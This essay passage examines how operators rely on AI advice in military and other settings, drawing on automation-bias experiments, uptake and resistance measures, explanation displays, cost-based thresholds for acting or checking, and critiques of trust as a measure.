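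In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two better measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates. In plain words they are:

uptake = wrong first judgements corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first judgements that met correct advice

resistance = correct first judgements kept against wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgements that met wrong advice

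The published names for uptake and resistance are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A perfect operator scores 1 on both. An operator who always follows the machine scores 1 for uptake and 0 for resistance, and one who never does scores the reverse. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both measures alongside the cruder agreement rate. Neither uptake nor resistance covers cases where the operator and the machine make the same mistake from the start.

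In an invented example, an operator labels 100 tracks before she sees the machine's labels. The machine labels 80 tracks correctly, including 20 that she got wrong. It mislabels the other 20, including 15 that she got right. Her unit then replaces a plain display with a chat assistant that explains every label.

| | Plain display | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
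| Agreement with the machine | 78% | 90% |
| Uptake | 10 of 20 (0.5) | 16 of 20 (0.8) |
| Resistance | 12 of 15 (0.8) | 6 of 15 (0.4) |
| Tracks right in the end | 82 | 82 |

The assistant could make the operator less accurate when the machine performs worse, but her commander might miss this risk because her trust has risen and her final accuracy has not changed. Suppose bad weather cuts the machine's accuracy to 40 tracks in 100, while her own accuracy and habits stay the same. She would then get 71 tracks right with the plain display, 56 with the assistant, and 75 without any advice.

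### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to identify it as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered advice. Participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

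Participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. For AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, which declines with knowledge. The evidence for the most knowledgeable group is thin, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The rates also include switches to correct advice, so they measure how easily people were persuaded rather than how often they were misled.

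The advice was correct in about half the rounds, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Nobody told the participants this. They did little better themselves, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds.

A follow-up study suggests that military personnel might do this task differently from the public, though Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect this. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

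In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include rounds where the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description made almost no difference to civilians.

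The researchers think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy, answered three years after the civilians, and got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Statistical adjustment can account for only some of these differences.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would mean that cadets were no better at accepting good advice. But that figure probably includes cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change, in which case it doesn't measure rejection. Cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easier rounds, and the study counts 516, so it seems to have included all of these rounds, not just those with correct advice. About 258 of them would have had correct advice, and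 the 229 "rejections" would be 89 per cent of those. People who got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often.

Kahn and colleagues also cite USS Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a correct machine, saying that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian. The Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that Aegis had the right altitude, but it found that the airliner was labeled "unknown, assumed enemy".

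### Drone alerts on a dashboard and in a chat window

The chat assistant in the invented example resembles one in a real experiment. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested software that detects cyber attacks on drones in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They recruited 57 people who had experience with AI, though not necessarily with drones. Each reviewed 20 alerts after the event, recording a judgement and then a final answer. The software was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six.

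One group saw only the software's verdict, another had a dashboard showing which data had influenced the verdict, and a third could ask a language model about the same evidence.

| Average score | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Uptake | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Resistance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

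Chat users gave up nearly nine in ten of their correct judgements when the software disagreed. They reported almost the same trust in it as dashboard users did, 4.23 against 4.20, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in reliance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers may have discouraged people from inspecting the data.

Without anyone reviewing its alerts, the software would have scored 0.70, about the same as the chat group and better than the group that saw only the verdict.

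Each person received wrong advice at most six times, and scores varied widely within each group. The statistical tests also compared all three groups at once, so the difference between dashboard and chat is less certain than the overall pattern.

### A trust meter for a chatbot

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to track users' trust continuously and compare it with a score for the system's trustworthiness. Fifteen people each used a chatbot for one session on a hiring, financial or legal task, producing 144 recorded steps. The screen showed both scores and warned the user when they were too far apart.

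The machine's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general-knowledge test, and changed when an observer judged that something had affected the system's trustworthiness. The same observer could secretly insert flaws into the answers. The score therefore did not measure the machine's reliability. Because it started so high, users appeared to trust the system too little at the start of all 15 sessions. The user's score depended mostly on whether they accepted the chatbot's answers.

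The user's score did not change in 16 of the 25 cases where the observers made the system worse. When the user apparently trusted the system too much, showing only a warning to verify the output left the score unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions. The scores were far enough apart to call for some response on 103 of the 144 steps, so users may have stopped noticing the warnings.

Correcting an answer closed the gap in all six cases of apparent over-trust, but largely because the observers then raised the machine's score, so the user might have learned nothing. Ding and colleagues say their findings describe the testbed, not its users. An armed force that wanted a similar meter in an operations room would first need a real measure of the machine's reliability.

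### Showing reliability, reasoning and uncertainty

US Army researchers often use a three-level scheme for what a machine should show its operator. In *The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI*, Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues (2026) describe the levels as the machine's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its predictions. They report no new experiment, but earlier researchers tested displays of this kind.

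In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues had participants act as an operator directing several uncrewed vehicles. A software agent recommended plans and was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Participants made better decisions when the display added the agent's reasoning, and better still when it also showed uncertainty. They took no longer to decide. The reasoning probably helped by letting them see what the agent had left out.

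Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) tested a simulated aid for identifying soldiers in combat. The aid reported "unknown" when it received no friendly reply, much as a ship does when an aircraft doesn't answer IFF. Participants relied on the "unknown" reports more appropriately when the researchers told them how reliable those reports were.

The best evidence from trained operators comes from civil aviation. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) put 30 instructor pilots in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence updated as conditions changed. The pilots who saw the updates stalled less often and were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working.

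Explanations can also increase trust in a poor system. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated detector. Students who learned why the detector might make mistakes relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports a similar problem from another experiment, in which explanations affected uptake but had no significant effect on resistance.

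### Would trained crews behave the same way?

None of these participants risked death by answering wrongly. The aircraft study had realistic time limits, but participants worked alone, without a commander, radio traffic or a manoeuvring ship. The cadets were future officers, not air defence operators. The instructor pilots were experts at their task but performed it in a simulator.

The machines were also wrong unusually often, in a half or a third of cases, because researchers need enough errors to analyze. Hawley argues in his work on Patriot crews that people stop checking a machine that rarely fails. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that automation bias caused more errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Crews with a very reliable system may therefore be worse at catching its errors than these experiments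 suggest, although fear of killing friendly forces could make them better at it.

The aircraft study also tested only one kind of error, following wrong advice. It could not test what people do when a machine gives no advice, which is closer to what happened on USS Gettysburg, where the crew relied on the absence of a friendly label.

The experiments are useful for finding displays that weaken an operator's judgement, but not for predicting how often a particular crew will err. A unit can measure how often its own operators accept or resist machine advice by running exercises with planted errors.

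### When to act and when to check

Even a well-calibrated operator needs to know how sure is sure enough. Let C be the cost of acting on a false item and M the cost of ignoring a true one. If the item has probability p of being true, acting on it costs (1 − p) × C on average and ignoring it costs p × M. Acting is cheaper only if

p > C ÷ (C + M)

Suppose a missile launcher has been reported, and hitting the wrong vehicle would be nine times as bad as letting a real launcher go. The threshold for a strike is then 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. If a wasted drone flight would be a ninth as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold for sending a drone to look is 0.1. A report with a 60 per cent chance of being true therefore justifies sending the drone but not striking.

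The probability that a contact is a missile must reflect current conditions. In the invented figures for Gettysburg, a contact that didn't answer IFF had an 83 per cent chance of being a missile when IFF was working, but a 9 per cent chance when IFF was losing half of the replies. If failing to stop a missile is nine times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, the threshold for firing is 10 per cent, so the crew should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second, though only by a narrow margin.

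Passing the threshold doesn't make an attack lawful, since the duty to verify a target still applies. Commanders should also agree on C and M beforehand, because a crew under attack can't weigh lives calmly.

A further check is worthwhile if it could change the decision and doesn't take too long. Suppose staff receive 100 launcher reports, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the strike threshold is still 0.9, which treats a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a missed launcher. Without a check, the staff should not strike, so they miss 80 real launchers, a loss of 80. A second, independent sensor that confirms 90 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones would confirm 72 true reports and 2 false ones. A confirmed report would then be 97 per cent likely to be true, so the staff could strike. The 2 wrong strikes would add 18 to the loss and the 8 missed launchers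 would add 8, for a total of 26 instead of 80.

The check therefore saves 54, but some of the 72 confirmed launchers may drive away while the staff wait. The check is worth the delay unless more than 54 of them (75 per cent) escape.

| Chance that the report is true | Best choice without a check | Check is worth the delay if the chance of escape is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Don't strike | Never worth it |
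| 80% | Don't strike | 75% |
| 95% | Strike | 36% |

If the probability started at 30 per cent, a confirmation would raise it only to 79 per cent, so the staff still could not strike. They would need a better sensor or several independent checks. If the second sensor shares the first one's faults, its confirmation would raise the probability by less than calculated here.

### What a unit can change

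A unit should decide how much to rely on a system separately for each task and condition. For example, it might accept the system's tank labels in the desert but use them in snow only as a reason to look again. The experiment with instructor pilots supports this, because information about the current case helped them more than an overall reliability figure. The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is weaker evidence, because the description didn't include how often the advice was right.

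Training should expose operators to machine errors. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The study is good evidence that such training improves checking, but its sample was too small to show reliably whether the training prevented wrong decisions. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that generative AI could create rare situations for such training, but they have not tested the idea.

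Operators could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants. People accepted wrong advice less often with these methods than with ordinary explanations, but they disliked the most effective designs. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a judgement first may therefore make operators less likely to accept correct advice as well as wrong advice.

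Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's advice is not enough by itself. All the participants in the drone experiment did this, and the chat users still abandoned most of their correct judgements. It also takes time that a crew facing a missile doesn't have. A targeting cell could use it for strikes that might kill civilians and for a random sample of other items. The recorded judgements would also provide the data for measuring uptake and resistance.

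The evidence for feedback on outcomes is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn gave everyone feedback in the practice rounds, so they had no comparison group without it. In Dzindolet's experiments, people who saw a detector make mistakes came to distrust even a reliable one, unless they knew why it might fail. Feedback should therefore include the machine's successes as well as its errors. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a system in which people and AI continually learn from each other, but tests it only in a computer simulation with no human participants. It cites an experiment with rescue robots in which this kind of learning improved people's understanding of the robot but not necessarily the team's performance.

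Exercises can give operators feedback before a war starts. After Minab, it emerged that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale records. Planting a few stale records in an exercise could have corrected that belief.

### Is trust the wrong thing to measure?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers pay too much attention to trust. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the path as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is injured. The tool was trustworthy and the hiker was right to believe it, but that doesn't settle whether taking the path was a good decision. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

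The Gettysburg case suggests that studies of trust can miss the operator's best option. A researcher studying trust would ask whether the captain should have believed his display, but his best option was to call the carrier. The chatbot testbed had a related problem, because the gap between its two scores did not show whether the user or the machine needed correcting.

Benk and Sokol accept that measuring trust is useful for well-defined problems. Whether a track is a friendly jet is such a problem, since it has a right answer that investigators can often establish later, but whether to strike a town on the first day of a war is not. The threshold rule also works only for well-defined problems, because it assumes that someone can list the options and quantify how bad each mistake would be.

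These critics want researchers to judge how people frame a problem and choose a strategy, but they admit that this is difficult and offer no way to score it. Measuring uptake and resistance avoids part of their criticism because researchers record what people do instead of what they say they feel. During an exercise, researchers could also record how often a crew seeks independent evidence before firing, which would have revealed the most important failure on Gettysburg.

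### Descriptions, predictions and plans

The second objection is that past reliability is a sound reason to trust some kinds of output but not others. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, accepts past reliability as a reason to trust software that classifies vehicles or describes the current situation, because people can check the results and retrain the model. He rejects it for plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not.

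He is right about plans, because nobody can observe how the rejected plan would have turned out, but he is less convincing about predictions. A staff can check "The battalion will cross the river within 48 hours" after two days, and can score hundreds of such predictions as meteorologists score forecasts. The scores become less useful when the enemy changes his behaviour or the commander acts on a prediction and prevents the event.

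Pfaff also repeats an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. The effect on attention is plausible, but a more reliable system can still be safer. If a system makes 10 errors in 100 labels and an alert operator catches 70 per cent of them, three get through. If a better system makes one error in 100 labels and a bored operator catches only 20 per cent of its errors, an average of 0.8 get through.

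Pfaff proposes judging how well people and machines together fit their surroundings, but he gives no scale or experimental results, so this measure can't yet replace error rates. An officer with a machine-written plan can still check the descriptions it relies on and ask the staff what they will do if its predictions are wrong.
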